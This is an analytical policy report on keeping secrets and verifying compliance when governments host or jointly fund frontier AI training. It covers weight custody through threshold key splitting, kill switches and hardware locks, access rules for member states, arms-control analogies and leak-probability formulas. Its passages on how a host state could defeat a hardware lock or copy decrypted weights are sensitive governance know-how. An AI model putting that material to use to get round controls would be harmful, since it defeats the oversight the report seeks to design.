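# Secrecy and Verification in International Arrangements to Host or Fund Frontier AI Training

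## What the arrangements are and what has to be kept secret

In an international arrangement to host or fund frontier AI training, a government offers land, electricity, chips or money so that a developer can build an advanced AI model across a border. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* defines frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. Governments that enter such an arrangement want to know that their partners use the computers as agreed and keep secret whatever they learn.

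### Training, weights, compute and licences

A developer makes a model by training it. A program runs data such as text or images through a very large set of adjustable numbers, measures how far the output misses the target, and shifts each number slightly to shrink the error. It repeats this many millions of times. The final numbers, called weights, make up the model. They fit on ordinary storage devices, so anyone who copies them has the model without having paid for the training.

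In this field, "compute" means the specialised chips that do this work and the data centres that hold them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines training as "large-scale" when it occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months, and estimates that frontier training in early 2025 used close to hundreds of thousands of chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates that the computing needed for frontier training has doubled about every six months for a decade, and that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

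That concentration gives a few governments leverage. They can require an export licence, which is permission to send a controlled product to a buyer abroad, and can attach conditions on how the product is used. The United States is the main supplier state, meaning the country whose law controls the chips. When Baker and colleagues wrote, it was restricting sales of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries. Baker and colleagues see a commercial case for checking how buyers use the chips, because a supplier state that could do so reliably would have less need for blanket bans and its chip companies could sell more.

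### Hosting, sharing and joint development

In a hosting arrangement, a foreign developer trains or runs models in a data centre on the host state's territory. The leading example is the 5-gigawatt UAE-US AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which the two countries announced in 2025, according to The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026).

Governments can also pay jointly for computers and let many users apply for time on them, as Europe's High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking does. BetaKit's *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities* reports that Canada has joined the Undertaking's network of 14 supercomputers and 19 "AI factories". Canadian researchers and businesses will be able to apply for time on JUPITER, a machine in Germany.

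Joint development goes further, because the member governments would build and govern one model together. At the frontier, this has only been proposed. A prominent design, in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), borrows from Intelsat, the international body that set up the first global communications satellite network. The United States would run the project day to day, and other countries would have a say in a small number of decisions.

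No group of governments is publicly known to be training a frontier model together, so claims about secrecy inside such a project rest on proposals and on older cases from other fields. Two ventures from 2026 come close to joint development. One is Tapestry, an open consortium. The industry-led AI Alliance announced in *Project Tapestry expands sovereign artificial intelligence network to Vietnam and India* (2026) that two small trials had coordinated training across four sites while each site kept its own data. In one trial, India's BharatGen trained jointly with Monash University in Australia. The other venture is Cohere, a Canadian AI company that is merging with Germany's Aleph Alpha. Canada will invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, according to Global News' *Ottawa to invest up to $1.6B in Canadian AI firm Cohere*.

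### The information to protect

Governments have begun to agree in general terms that AI technology needs protection. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including the UAE, the UK, Japan and India, signed the San Francisco Declaration (News, *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains*, 2026). The declaration is part of Pax Silica, a US initiative on AI supply chains. It covers goods, software and knowledge whose theft or illicit transfer would give a hostile actor a military, intelligence or economic advantage, according to The National. An official drafting a hosting or funding agreement needs a more detailed list, because the party harmed by a leak differs from item to item.

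| Information | What it consists of | Who suffers from a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The finished model, or a saved copy from partway through training | The developer, whose product a rival now has for free; the supplier state, which can no longer decide who uses the model; the public, if the new holder strips out the safeguards |
| Training methods | Model design, learning algorithms and their settings | The developer and its home country, because rivals can repeat the gains on their own chips |
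| Data | Training material and users' prompts | The people and organisations in the records; any government that contributed files |
| Evaluation results | Measured abilities and weaknesses, including dangerous ones | Governments that rely on the model, because attackers learn where it fails; the developer |
| Existence and timing of a run | Start date, size, expected finish | Member governments, because rivals gain time to respond |
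| Site security | Floor plans, guards, network layout, staff access | The host state and every tenant of the building |
| Verification data | Logs, power readings, inspectors' test questions | The inspected party, whose activity the logs describe; the verifier, whose tests lose their value |

A leak occurs when this information reaches someone not entitled to it, whether through theft, disclosure, carelessness or an official decision. The types of information differ in how they leak and how long they matter. Leaking weights involves transferring a large file, whereas an engineer can remember a training method and describe it in conversation. The start date of a run loses its value once the developer announces the model, but a floor plan stays useful to an intruder for as long as the building stands.

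Verification data is the easiest secret to overlook. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) gives two reasons why the verifier (whoever checks that a party keeps its commitments) also has secrets. A test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer that knows the test questions in advance can train a model to pass them, which defeats their purpose. For the party being checked, the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even a site's location or computing capacity can reveal other strategically sensitive information.

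### Two assurances that pull against each other

Verification means checking a party's claims about what it does, such as how many chips it holds, what they compute, and which tests a model has passed. Non-disclosure is a promise by an informed party (anyone who holds protected information) to keep that information from those not entitled to it. An arrangement needs both, but each makes the other harder.

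If a host state has promised not to let a particular foreign army use its chips, a verifier may ask for the job records to check. These show who rented the machines, for how long and at what scale, and detailed ones may reveal how a tenant designs its models. Handing them over would betray the tenants' trust, but refusing would leave the supplier state with only the host's word. Baker and colleagues deal with the problem partly by definition. They count any unauthorised access as a leak but treat narrow access, solely for checking agreed rules, as authorised. This leaves open what the verifier will do with what it learns.

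The fullest account of this conflict comes from the study of weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states spend so much on arms when an agreement to hold back would leave both sides richer. They find that fear of secret cheating is only part of the answer, because a state can prove its good faith by letting inspectors in. It refuses when inspectors would also see things that make it easier to defeat.

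In their model one state may arm in secret, and another watches and can respond with war or with arms of its own, at a cost to both. A deal has to satisfy a transparency requirement: the inspected state must expect to lose by cheating. Slightly simplified in notation, the condition is

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

τ is the chance that monitoring catches a cheat in any one period, λ is the chance that a period's effort to arm succeeds, and k is the cost of that effort. G is what the cheat gains by succeeding, compared with its position after punishment. S is the total value the deal saves both sides, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the reward the cheat may forfeit, weighted by the chance of forfeiting it. It includes λ because successful arming also becomes visible and ends the deal. A larger gain from cheating requires better monitoring.

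The deal must also meet a security requirement, which is that inspection must not strengthen the inspecting state so much that it would rather attack, or start arming, than stay in the deal. The first requirement sets a minimum level of openness, and the security requirement sets a maximum. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no agreement is possible.

An invented example illustrates the window. The disputed stake is worth 100, and a breakdown would leave the inspecting state with 70 and the inspected state with 20, so a deal saves 10. An attempt to arm lowers the inspected state's payoff by 1, succeeds one time in five, and if successful raises that state's value from a conflict to 50; δ is 0.99. If inspection reveals nothing except cheating, it has to catch a cheat about 37% of the time in each period. If arming would raise the inspected state's value from a conflict to 60 instead,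 the required rate is about 62%. With the original numbers, the window's upper limit is the point at which inspection raises the inspecting state's value from a conflict from 70 to about 75. Beyond that point, no division of the stake keeps both sides in the deal. Coe and Vaynman also prove, counterintuitively, that the two sides can always strike a deal if inspection reveals nothing except cheating, however tempting it is to cheat.

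Their cases support the argument in different ways. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had concealed the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as proof of guilt. In the 1980s talks on intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them at its own plants. Negotiators reached the 1987 treaty after narrowing the access and devising a sensor for the exit of a missile factory. The sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of other missiles.

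### From weapons to training runs

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because spies and newspapers could count hulls in a shipyard. They reached no agreement on aircraft, because a civilian factory could switch to making bombers. A large data centre resembles the shipyard in one respect: outsiders can find it. Working out what its chips are computing is closer to the aircraft problem, and Baker and colleagues stress that locating a data centre is far from knowing how it is used. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) separates three aims: locating chips, confirming that known chips are not doing a large training run, and confirming that a model's test results are genuine. Outside observation can help far more with the first aim than with the other two.

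Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, turn this contrast into a general rule and test it on 24 military technologies. Their rule is that agreement is hardest when inspectors cannot easily tell military from civilian use and the technology is used throughout the armed forces and the economy. Nuclear power has only the first feature, so states could tolerate intrusive inspection of their reactors. They argue that AI will have both, and they call the obstacles to controlling it insurmountable.

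The training run is in some ways a worse case than the missile plant. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the inspected state can end access and recover its earlier position, but a state whose AI weights have been copied can't undo the copying. The inspecting state in their model also benefits from what it has seen only by turning to conflict, whereas a partner that has secretly copied the weights can use them while the agreement continues.

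The parties also differ, mostly in ways that help. Coe and Vaynman studied adversaries, whereas the members of a hosting or funding arrangement are usually partners. A supplier state that catches a violation can withhold the next shipment of chips, a far less drastic response than war, and a host that depends on those shipments has a lot to lose. Coe and Vaynman also find that inspection poses less of a security risk where few other secrets are "colocated" with the thing inspected, which favours commercial data centres away from military bases. But hosting complicates the roles in their model. The secrets on the chips often belong to a foreign tenant, so inspecting the host can expose the tenant's secrets, and the host itself has more access to those secrets than any inspector does.

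Vaynman and Volpe assume that a check needs access to the inner workings of an AI system. Whether their pessimism holds for training runs depends largely on whether engineers can build a check that doesn't expose those workings to the other side. Harack replies that software can now do the inspection. Both sides read the checking program in advance, it runs on the private data, and only the result comes out, much as with the missile sensor. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the developer Anthropic have demonstrated such an exchange. Harack thinks current versions are good enough for commercial models but would not trust them against a determined great power.

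*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states could check AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), an earlier study of the nuclear record, reached a similar view, provided there was substantial preparation. But the UN Scientific Advisory Board reports widely varying expert estimates for chip-based checks between states, from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. So far there has been a working demonstration among cooperative parties, but no system has yet been shown to withstand rival intelligence services trying to break it.

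But a check need not be perfect. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which applies Coe and Vaynman's work to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), concludes that controls could succeed even if the balance between transparency and security is less than ideal. The inequality above supports the same conclusion, since the chance of detection it requires is less than 100%.

The first remedy Coe and Vaynman propose is a third party that sees everything and reports only whether the inspected state has complied. Such a body would have to be harder to infiltrate than the UN inspectors in Iraq were. In September 2026, 22 political leaders asked UN members to explore an institution that could, among other things, enable verification of frontier AI, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Their statement is not binding, and neither the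 United States nor China signed it.

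## Deciding which government learns what and who holds the weights

The partners have to settle what they will tell a government before it promises secrecy. An official can list the information the arrangement will produce, ask what each member needs to know in order to vote, pay or protect itself, and then assign the narrowest access that meets those needs. Basing access on need instead of rank or financial contribution keeps a large funder from collecting secrets it doesn't need for any of its decisions.

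### From needs to access

What a member government needs to know depends on what it is voting on. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives the detailed plan for the Intelsat-style project. The project aims to build AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can. Member governments would vote on which company develops the model, what limits its guiding rules must contain, when to deploy it and when to release its weights. To vote on deployment, a government needs to know what the model can do, which tests it failed and how hard the testers tried, but it doesn't need the learning algorithm. To vote on the developer, it needs bids and security records but no information about any model.

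A government that only pays for the project needs less information. It wants to know that its money bought the chips and that the chips were used for the project. It can check both with invoices, chip counts and total hours of use, none of which reveal how anyone designs a model.

Protection depends mostly on timely warning. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) designs a reporting system for a project run by the US government alone. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, such as every quarter, and also whenever "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grew by a set factor or a model showed an ability on an agreed list. AI companies' safety frameworks suggest a range for that factor: OpenAI tests again at every doubling, Anthropic at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase. The threshold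 for reporting an ability would be well below the threshold for halting work, so that leaders hear of a danger before they have to act on it.

For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse points to CRITIC, an American alert system from 1959. In its first year, it cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. But all the recipients in her design belong to one project and one government. A joint project would have to decide whether the other member governments receive an alert at the same time as the lead government. A member told a day late has one less day to defend itself, and will wonder whether other information is also being delayed.

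For a project whose members vote on deployment, these needs lead to an allocation roughly like this one:

| Information | What a member needs it for | Access that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Using the model | Use through the project's servers; no government holds a readable copy |
| Training methods | Judging whether a run is safe to start | A few cleared specialists read a summary on site |
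| Data | Checking how the project uses the member's own files | Each contributor sees the records for its own files |
| Evaluation results | Voting on deployment; preparing defences | Cleared specialists read everything; ministers receive findings |
| Existence and timing of a run | Voting on the run and paying for it | All voting members, shortly before the vote |
| Site security | Trusting the building | The host and the project's security staff; other members receive an inspector's verdict |
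| Verification data | Knowing whether partners comply | The verifier; members receive the verdict |

The line on timing is open to dispute. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. Belfield argues that the organisers would have to tell the partners each run's date, length, compute use and datasets. That makes a run harder to hide, which he considers an advantage because the partners could share some of these facts with rivals and calm fears of a surprise. A project that wants to reassure its rivals will therefore guard the timing of its runs less closely than one that wants to outpace them.

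### Full sharing, results only, or a cleared team

With full sharing, every member sees everything. No government has to rely on another's summary, and each could continue the work if the project broke up. But any member could also leave with the model, and a thief would only need to break into the least careful member. Belfield recalls the physicist Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee with British citizenship who was perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project. He also lists several American spies in the same network, so a ban on foreigners would not have stopped the leaks. Full sharing makes sense for material the project plans to publish anyway, such as research on making models safe.

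If members receive only results, very few people hold secrets. But members then depend on whoever writes the reports, and a lead government has a motive to slant them before a vote it wants to win. A score alone is also hard to interpret. A model may score low on a test of weapons knowledge because it lacks the knowledge, or because the testers gave up early.

Members who can use a model but hold no copy can also lose access to it, as European governments did in the summer of 2026. According to Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey's *Access is Not Safety*, Anthropic gave the EU's cybersecurity agency and NATO, among others, access to Claude Mythos 5, a model with advanced hacking abilities, on 2 June. Ten days later the US Department of Commerce ordered the company to cut off every foreign national. It lifted the order on 1 July. *Access is Not Safety* concludes that access is not enough, and that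 mid-sized countries need a say in how developers train and oversee models. The episode is a reason for drafters of a joint project to guarantee members' use of the model in the agreement and to place some of the servers outside the lead country.

The compromise is for each government to send a small team of vetted specialists, who read the detailed evidence on the project's premises and give their minister a judgement. With ten people from each of nine governments, 90 outsiders would see the evidence. Ministers then vote on evidence they cannot read, which parliaments may dislike. Belfield also warns that secrecy can shut out the people who would have caught a mistake. Closed circles of analysts, for example, helped produce the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" scares of the Cold War.

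Vetting is another obstacle. Belfield describes American government sites where workers must be citizens, undergo checks of their finances and private lives, accept travel restrictions, and work in windowless rooms without personal devices. A multinational team can't meet a citizens-only rule, so member governments would have to accept one another's clearances. Forethought picks the Five Eyes (the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as founders partly because they already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information. It includes four other founders, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, because of their place in the chip industry, and they would need comparably strong clearance arrangements.

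For members that vote, the cleared team is the best default, provided that it reads evaluation evidence but not the details of training methods, which people on the team could remember and take home. Results are enough for funders without a vote.

### What the published designs settle and leave open

Unlike the joint projects proposed by Forethought and Belfield, two others would proceed without the United States. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, argue for a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with real AI capacity but too little to reach the frontier alone. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, estimates that such an effort would cost about $500 billion over four years and doubts that any government will pay for it.

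| Proposal | Who decides | What governments learn | Who holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Nine founders and later members; the US has 52% of the votes | No reading rules | Each founder holds a part; two thirds of the founders must agree to decrypt |
| Belfield | The US government, after notifying and consulting allies | Timing, length, compute and datasets of a run | A US site under US security; perhaps also licensed bodies in member countries |
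| Abecassis and colleagues | Appointed leaders under the oversight of member states | Research findings, shared regularly | The founders choose later |
| Leicht | A company-like leadership | Whatever government liaisons pass on | No rule |

Forethought has given control the most thought, but the draft treaty appended to its proposal leaves out several of the proposal's safeguards. The draft has no clause on secrecy, split weights or kill switches. The main proposal also requires major decisions to have two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders, while the draft treaty requires only two thirds of the votes.

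That omission could let the United States pass major decisions alone. It would hold 52% of the shares, the other founders 15% between them and countries in good standing 10%, which leaves 23% for outside buyers. Companies may buy from that 23%, but their shares carry no vote. If companies bought all of it and the project counted only the other shares, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, which would be enough. Forethought offers its text as work in progress and expects many specifics to be wrong, so this is a warning to anyone who copies the wording.

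Abecassis and colleagues want members to share research findings while protecting industrial secrets. They observe that frontier developers rely much more on trade secrets than on patents. A patented method stays protected after publication, but a trade secret does not, and their Blueprint has no test for telling a finding from a secret. The Blueprint's flexible membership, which ranges from founders to research partners, makes this problem worse.

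The Blueprint does protect data, through federated learning. Each country trains on its own files and sends the others only the resulting adjustments to the weights. A companion article on the OECD's AI website, *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, stresses that the data never leave the country, but it doesn't mention that each site normally needs a working copy of the model in order to train it. The article also wants each country to run the finished model independently, which puts a lasting copy in every member state. Keeping data at home by distributing the weights may be a good trade for governments that worry mainly about citizens' records, but it is a poor one for a model that could help an attacker. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey add that nobody has yet demonstrated the newer methods of distributed training at the scale of the largest frontier models.

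Leicht relies mainly on "project czars", politicians of roughly ministerial rank, each appointed by a participating country and supported by an expert team. The czars handle all communication between the project and the governments, and stay out of the technical work. Leicht wants this separation so that officials do not slow the researchers down, but it would also keep training methods away from most officials. The weakness is that each government depends on its czar for everything it learns about the project. Other countries could buy guaranteed access at a tier below membership, without full voting rights, which fits the rule that access should follow decisions.

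Leicht's hiring plan creates a harder problem. The project would catch up by recruiting from American developers, whose staff would bring half-secret techniques with them, a practice Leicht calls a somewhat legal form of industrial espionage. A project of some 3,000 technical staff that depends on such hiring would have to stop its own staff from taking techniques to other employers in the same way. Leicht also expects the United States to tempt member governments away one at a time. He proposes locking in each member's money and equipment, but a government that left would keep what it had learned.

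Belfield gives allies the weakest formal position, in which they can object or leave. He compares this to the Joint Strike Fighter, the American-led combat aircraft programme, in which three tiers of partners received technology, subcontracts and places in the delivery queue according to what they paid. Partners in an AI project might use the model through central servers, or the project might send the weights to licensed companies or agencies in their countries. In that case, monitors would watch for copying and for retraining that adds dangerous abilities. The fighter programme is a poor guide to sharing weights, because weights can be copied far faster than a jet can be built, and each licensed site adds another complete copy to guard.

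None of the four designs specifies what each member may read or what a departing member must return or destroy.

### Europe's jointly funded computers

Europe's High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking has rules in force, and it avoids most of these disputes because its members share machines rather than a model. The Undertaking owns or co-owns its supercomputers and leaves their operation to host centres, according to a 2021 presentation from ENCCS, Sweden's competence centre for supercomputing. The founding regulation (EUR-Lex) ties voting rights on buying and running machines to financial contributions. It also provides for direct access for uses that the EU considers essential to its security and defence.

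EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems* offers ordinary users from European organisations free computing time for open science. They must make their results openly available and report on their work afterwards. The Undertaking manages between 35% and 50% of each machine's capacity in this way.

In January 2026, *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* created a legal basis for AI gigafactories, which are sites for building and running very large models. The EU pays up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, participating states pay at least as much as the EU, and a consortium covers the rest. Access time is proportional to the money paid, so a government that bears a tenth of the cost gets a tenth of the hours. Its payment does not entitle it to a copy of the models other users train.

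Under the regulation, the EU can keep companies from non-participating countries out of the consortium if they threaten its security. Some may still join if they meet requirements that include safeguarding classified information, and companies from countries with a cooperation agreement are in principle exempt from the restrictions. Council of the EU (2025) documents present the stronger safeguards as a defence of strategic assets. A body of representatives from the European Commission and the paying states must approve in advance any access deal with a foreign entity that raises security concerns. It must also approve the relocation of critical assets outside the EU.

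Each January the host must also deliver an audit report on how users spent the EU's share of the time. If the EU pays its full 17% of the equipment cost and the states pay the same, the consortium pays the remaining 66%, but the annual audit doesn't cover the consortium's hours. The regulation requires only that each hosting agreement provide for "effective and proportionate scrutiny" of those hours, so how much the EU can see will depend on how well its lawyers negotiate each contract.

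An official can borrow a good deal from the regulation: computing time in proportion to payment, prior approval of foreign users, and a yearly audit with a fixed date. It doesn't cover custody of a closed model's weights. It allows free computing time for frontier models only if they are open and their developers make them widely available, so nobody needs to guard their weights.

### Splitting the key

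Forethought would let the founders decrypt the weights only if two thirds of them agree, "if technically feasible". Cutting the file into nine pieces would not achieve this, since the model needs all of its weights and a single refusal would disable it. Threshold custody splits the decryption key instead. With nine holders and six needed, it works as follows:

1. The project encrypts the weights with a key, which is a long random number. Without the key the file is useless, so it can sit in ordinary storage.
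2. A program turns the key into nine shares. Any six of them rebuild the key, and any five reveal nothing about it. The program then erases the key.
3. Each government keeps one share in a secure device under its own guard.
4. When the project wants to run the model, it asks all nine governments. Those that agree send their shares to a machine that the members have inspected.
5. The machine rebuilds the key from six shares, decrypts the weights and loads them onto the chips.
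6. When the job is done, the machine erases the key and the readable weights.

The mathematics is simple, and goes back to a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose that two shares are to be enough. The key is then the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder receives a different point on that line. Two points fix the line and therefore the key. One point alone fits a line to every possible height. For a threshold of six, the program uses a curve with five random coefficients,

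f(x) = K + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

where K is the key and holder number i receives the value f(i). Six points determine the curve and five do not. In practice the program calculates with remainders after division by a large prime number, so that five shares give no hint of the sixth.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that an adversary has a 5% chance of compromising any given holder in a year, independently of the others. If each of the nine governments kept a full copy of the weights, the chance of losing at least one copy would be 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. With split keys the adversary needs six shares, and the chance of getting them is

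Σ C(9,k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95⁹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 6 to k = 9,

which comes to about one in a million. C(9,k) is the number of ways to choose k holders out of nine.

Raising the threshold makes theft harder and obstruction easier. If four of nine holders refuse, only five shares remain and the model stays locked. Four holders could also lose their shares through fire, error or sabotage. The last column below assumes a 5% yearly chance of such a loss for each holder, again independently:

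| Shares needed | Yearly chance that a thief collects enough | Holders who can block use | Yearly chance that this many lose their shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 1 in 30,000 | 5 | 1 in 30,000 |
| 6 of 9 | 1 in 870,000 | 4 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 7 of 9 | 1 in 39 million | 3 | 1 in 120 |

The political effects of the six-share threshold matter as much as the probabilities. Each government holds one key share regardless of how much it has paid, so the United States, with 52% of the votes, would still need five partners to decrypt the model. The Five Eyes together would be one share short. The four chip-industry countries could block decryption by withholding their shares, and six of the eight other founders could decrypt the model without American consent. A US government might well refuse to accept this. It could ask for a rule that its share is always required, but that would let it block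 every use by itself.

The one-in-a-million figure holds only if an adversary starts afresh each year, but a thief can keep stolen shares. If the governments never replaced their shares, each would face a 23% chance of compromise over five years, and the chance that a thief held six would rise to about 1 in 170. Issuing new shares every year and destroying the old ones prevents this build-up.

The assumption that thefts are independent is the weaker one. Nine governments may buy their secure devices from the same manufacturer, and close allies share networks and intelligence staff. If there is one chance in a thousand each year that a common flaw exposes every share, the total annual risk is about one in a thousand, and protection against separate thefts hardly reduces it. Using different suppliers and separately written software helps against a common flaw, but a powerful member can still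 obtain shares by pressing or paying its allies one at a time, as Leicht expects the United States to do with members of a rival project.

The last and most basic limit is that chips have to work on unencrypted numbers, so the weights exist in usable form wherever the model runs. Someone who controls that site may copy them even after six governments have properly agreed to a job. Confidential computing, in which the chip keeps data encrypted everywhere outside its own protected area, makes copying harder but not impossible. During training, the weights are exposed for months because the program continually changes them. Threshold custody therefore protects finished models and saved copies in storage, but gives much less protection against the country that hosts the run.

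### Whether a kill switch restrains the host

Forethought's proposal relies partly on kill switches to deter the United States from seizing the project's data centres once they have produced AGI. Half of the centres would be in the United States, and the leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to switches that shut the centres down.

If the switch works by sending an "off" signal, the host can cut the cable before the signal arrives. A sturdier design makes the chips stop unless they receive new, signed permission from the members every few days, so cutting the cable shuts down the host's own machines. To keep them running, the host would have to defeat a lock built into the hardware, and it has the hardware, engineers and time to try. Here the host is the United States, so it also has the leading chip designer, Nvidia, within its borders. Other members would want to inspect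 both the lock's design and the chips that carry it.

Even a perfect lock applies only to the project's chips. A government that had copied the readable weights could run the model in another data centre, even if its partners switched off the project's own. Abecassis and colleagues put the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%. The switch is most useful before a model is finished, because a stoppage then interrupts training and leaves the host with only a half-trained model to take.

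The location of the data centres restrains a host more reliably. If they are split evenly, the other founders can physically shut down their half, whatever happens to the signal. If the host had four fifths, they could withhold only one fifth. Forethought also suggests that partners could refuse to supply chips and the machines that make them. This would hurt the host slowly, because chips already installed would keep working. These measures would delay a government determined to take over and make the seizure obvious, but they would not prevent it.

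If any one of nine leaders can use the switch to stop the run, an adversary needs to deceive or hack only one of them. If each leader has a 5% chance per year of being compromised this way, the chance that at least one will be is again 37%. Requiring three leaders to act together cuts the risk to less than 1% and still lets the partners stop the run over the host's objection. Stopping should take fewer governments than decrypting, because a mistaken halt wastes time and money, whereas nobody can take back a copied model.

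## Estimating how leakage risk grows with the number of informed parties

The 37% chance that at least one of nine governments loses its copy of the weights comes from a simple formula that applies to any group of informed parties. Its inputs are hard to estimate because governments hide most of the evidence about their own leaks, and the cases that became public are a skewed sample.

### The basic formula

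Suppose that every party has the same chance p of leaking within a year, and that a leak by one party makes a leak by another neither more nor less likely. One party then keeps the secret for a year with probability 1 − p. All n parties keep it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Over t years, each party has to get through every one of those years without leaking, and the chance becomes

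1 − (1 − p)ⁿᵗ

If each government has an independent 5% chance of leaking each year, an illustrative figure, three governments have a 14% chance of at least one leak in one year and a 54% chance over five years. For nine governments, the chances are 37% and 90%. The table also covers a more careful group, at 1% a year, and two other group sizes.

| Informed governments | 5% each, one year | 5% each, five years | 1% each, one year | 1% each, five years |
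|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 23% | 1% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 54% | 3% | 14% |
| 9 | 37% | 90% | 9% | 36% |
| 20 | 64% | 99% | 18% | 63% |

The total yearly risk of a leak grows almost in proportion to the number of governments while it is small, and more slowly after that. If each government has a 5% chance of leaking in a given year, the second adds nearly five percentage points to the total and the tenth adds only about three, because one of the other nine may well have leaked the secret already.

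In the formula, risk depends on the number of parties multiplied by the number of years, so nine governments that keep a secret for one year run the same risk as three that keep it for three years. A secret that only has to be kept briefly can therefore be shared with more people. Suppose nine governments each have a 5% chance per year of leaking. If they learn a run's start date three months before the developer announces it, the risk of a leak is 11%, compared with 90% for a secret they have to keep for five years.

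An official can also start from an acceptable level of risk and calculate how reliable each government must be. If the members will accept a 10% chance of a leak over five years, each of three governments has to keep its own risk to 0.7% a year, and each of nine to 0.23%. A few years without a leak can't prove that governments are this reliable. If nine governments go five years without one, the true risk per government could still be as high as 6.4% a year, because at that rate they would have a clean record one time in twenty. There may also have been leaks that nobody noticed.

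### A rate taken from exposed secrets

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, took a rate from real cases instead of assuming one. He wanted to know how long a large conspiracy, such as a faked Moon landing, could stay hidden, and he published his answer in the journal PLOS ONE. His model counts individual people and assumes that a leak by any one of them exposes the whole secret. For a group that stays the same size, it is

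L = 1 − e^(−φt), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

L is the chance of exposure within t years, N is the number of people who know the secret, p is each person's chance of leaking in a year, and φ is the expected number of leaks per year. At low risks, this formula gives almost the same answer as the basic formula applied to people instead of governments.

To find p, Grimes used three secrets that insiders made public. Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed PRISM, an internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), after about six years. Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld penicillin from African-American men with syphilis, 25 years after it had become clearly unethical. Frederic Whitehurst exposed unsound forensic work at the FBI, six years after the bureau had learned of the problem. Grimes assumed that by the time each secret came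 out, the odds of exposure had reached at least 50%. That gives a lower limit for the rate:

p > 1 − (1 − ln 2 / t)^(1/N)

For PRISM he set N at 30,000, the agency's entire staff, and t at six years, which gives 4.09 leaks per million people per year. Tuskegee, with 6,700 people, gives almost the same figure. The FBI case, with 500 people, gives 245 per million, about 60 times the PRISM rate.

Grimes did his main calculations with the lowest rate, to give the conspirators the benefit of the doubt. At that rate a project with 3,000 informed people, the size of the technical staff in Leicht's plan, has a 5.9% chance of exposure over five years, and one with 7,500 people has a 14% chance. Grimes puts the largest group that can stay under 5% for five years at about 2,500 people. But the answer changes enormously with the choice of case and with how one counts the people and the years:

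| Basis for the rate | Leaks per million people per year | 3,000 people, five years | 7,500 people, five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, all 30,000 staff informed | 4.1 | 6% | 14% |
| Tuskegee, 6,700 informed | 4.2 | 6% | 14% |
| FBI, counting from the laboratory's founding in 1932 | 21 | 26% | 52% |
| PRISM, if only 1,000 staff were informed | 123 | 79% | 95% |
| FBI, counting from 1992 | 245 | 93% | 99% |

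The figure of 1,000 for PRISM is invented, but Grimes himself thinks that far fewer than 30,000 people knew about the programme.

Much of Hagen's criticism in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022) is that an institution's size is a poor guide to how many of its people know a particular secret. He also objects that Grimes's sample contains only secrets that came out. Nobody can list the secrets that people have kept. One of the three cases, the Tuskegee study, was hardly a secret, since researchers had described it in medical journals.

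Leaving out secrets that people kept inflates the estimated leak rate, while counting staff who knew nothing lowers it. Three cases are too few to show which error is larger. A comment in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) calls the input values "completely unsupportable".

Readers also criticized the equations, and Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced the formula for groups whose size changes over time. The results for constant groups stand. The new formula is useful for an AI project because people who leave still know what they learned. If a project of 3,000 replaces a tenth of its staff every year, 4,500 people will have known its secrets by the end of the fifth year. At Grimes's lowest rate, this turnover raises the five-year risk from 5.9% to 7.3%.

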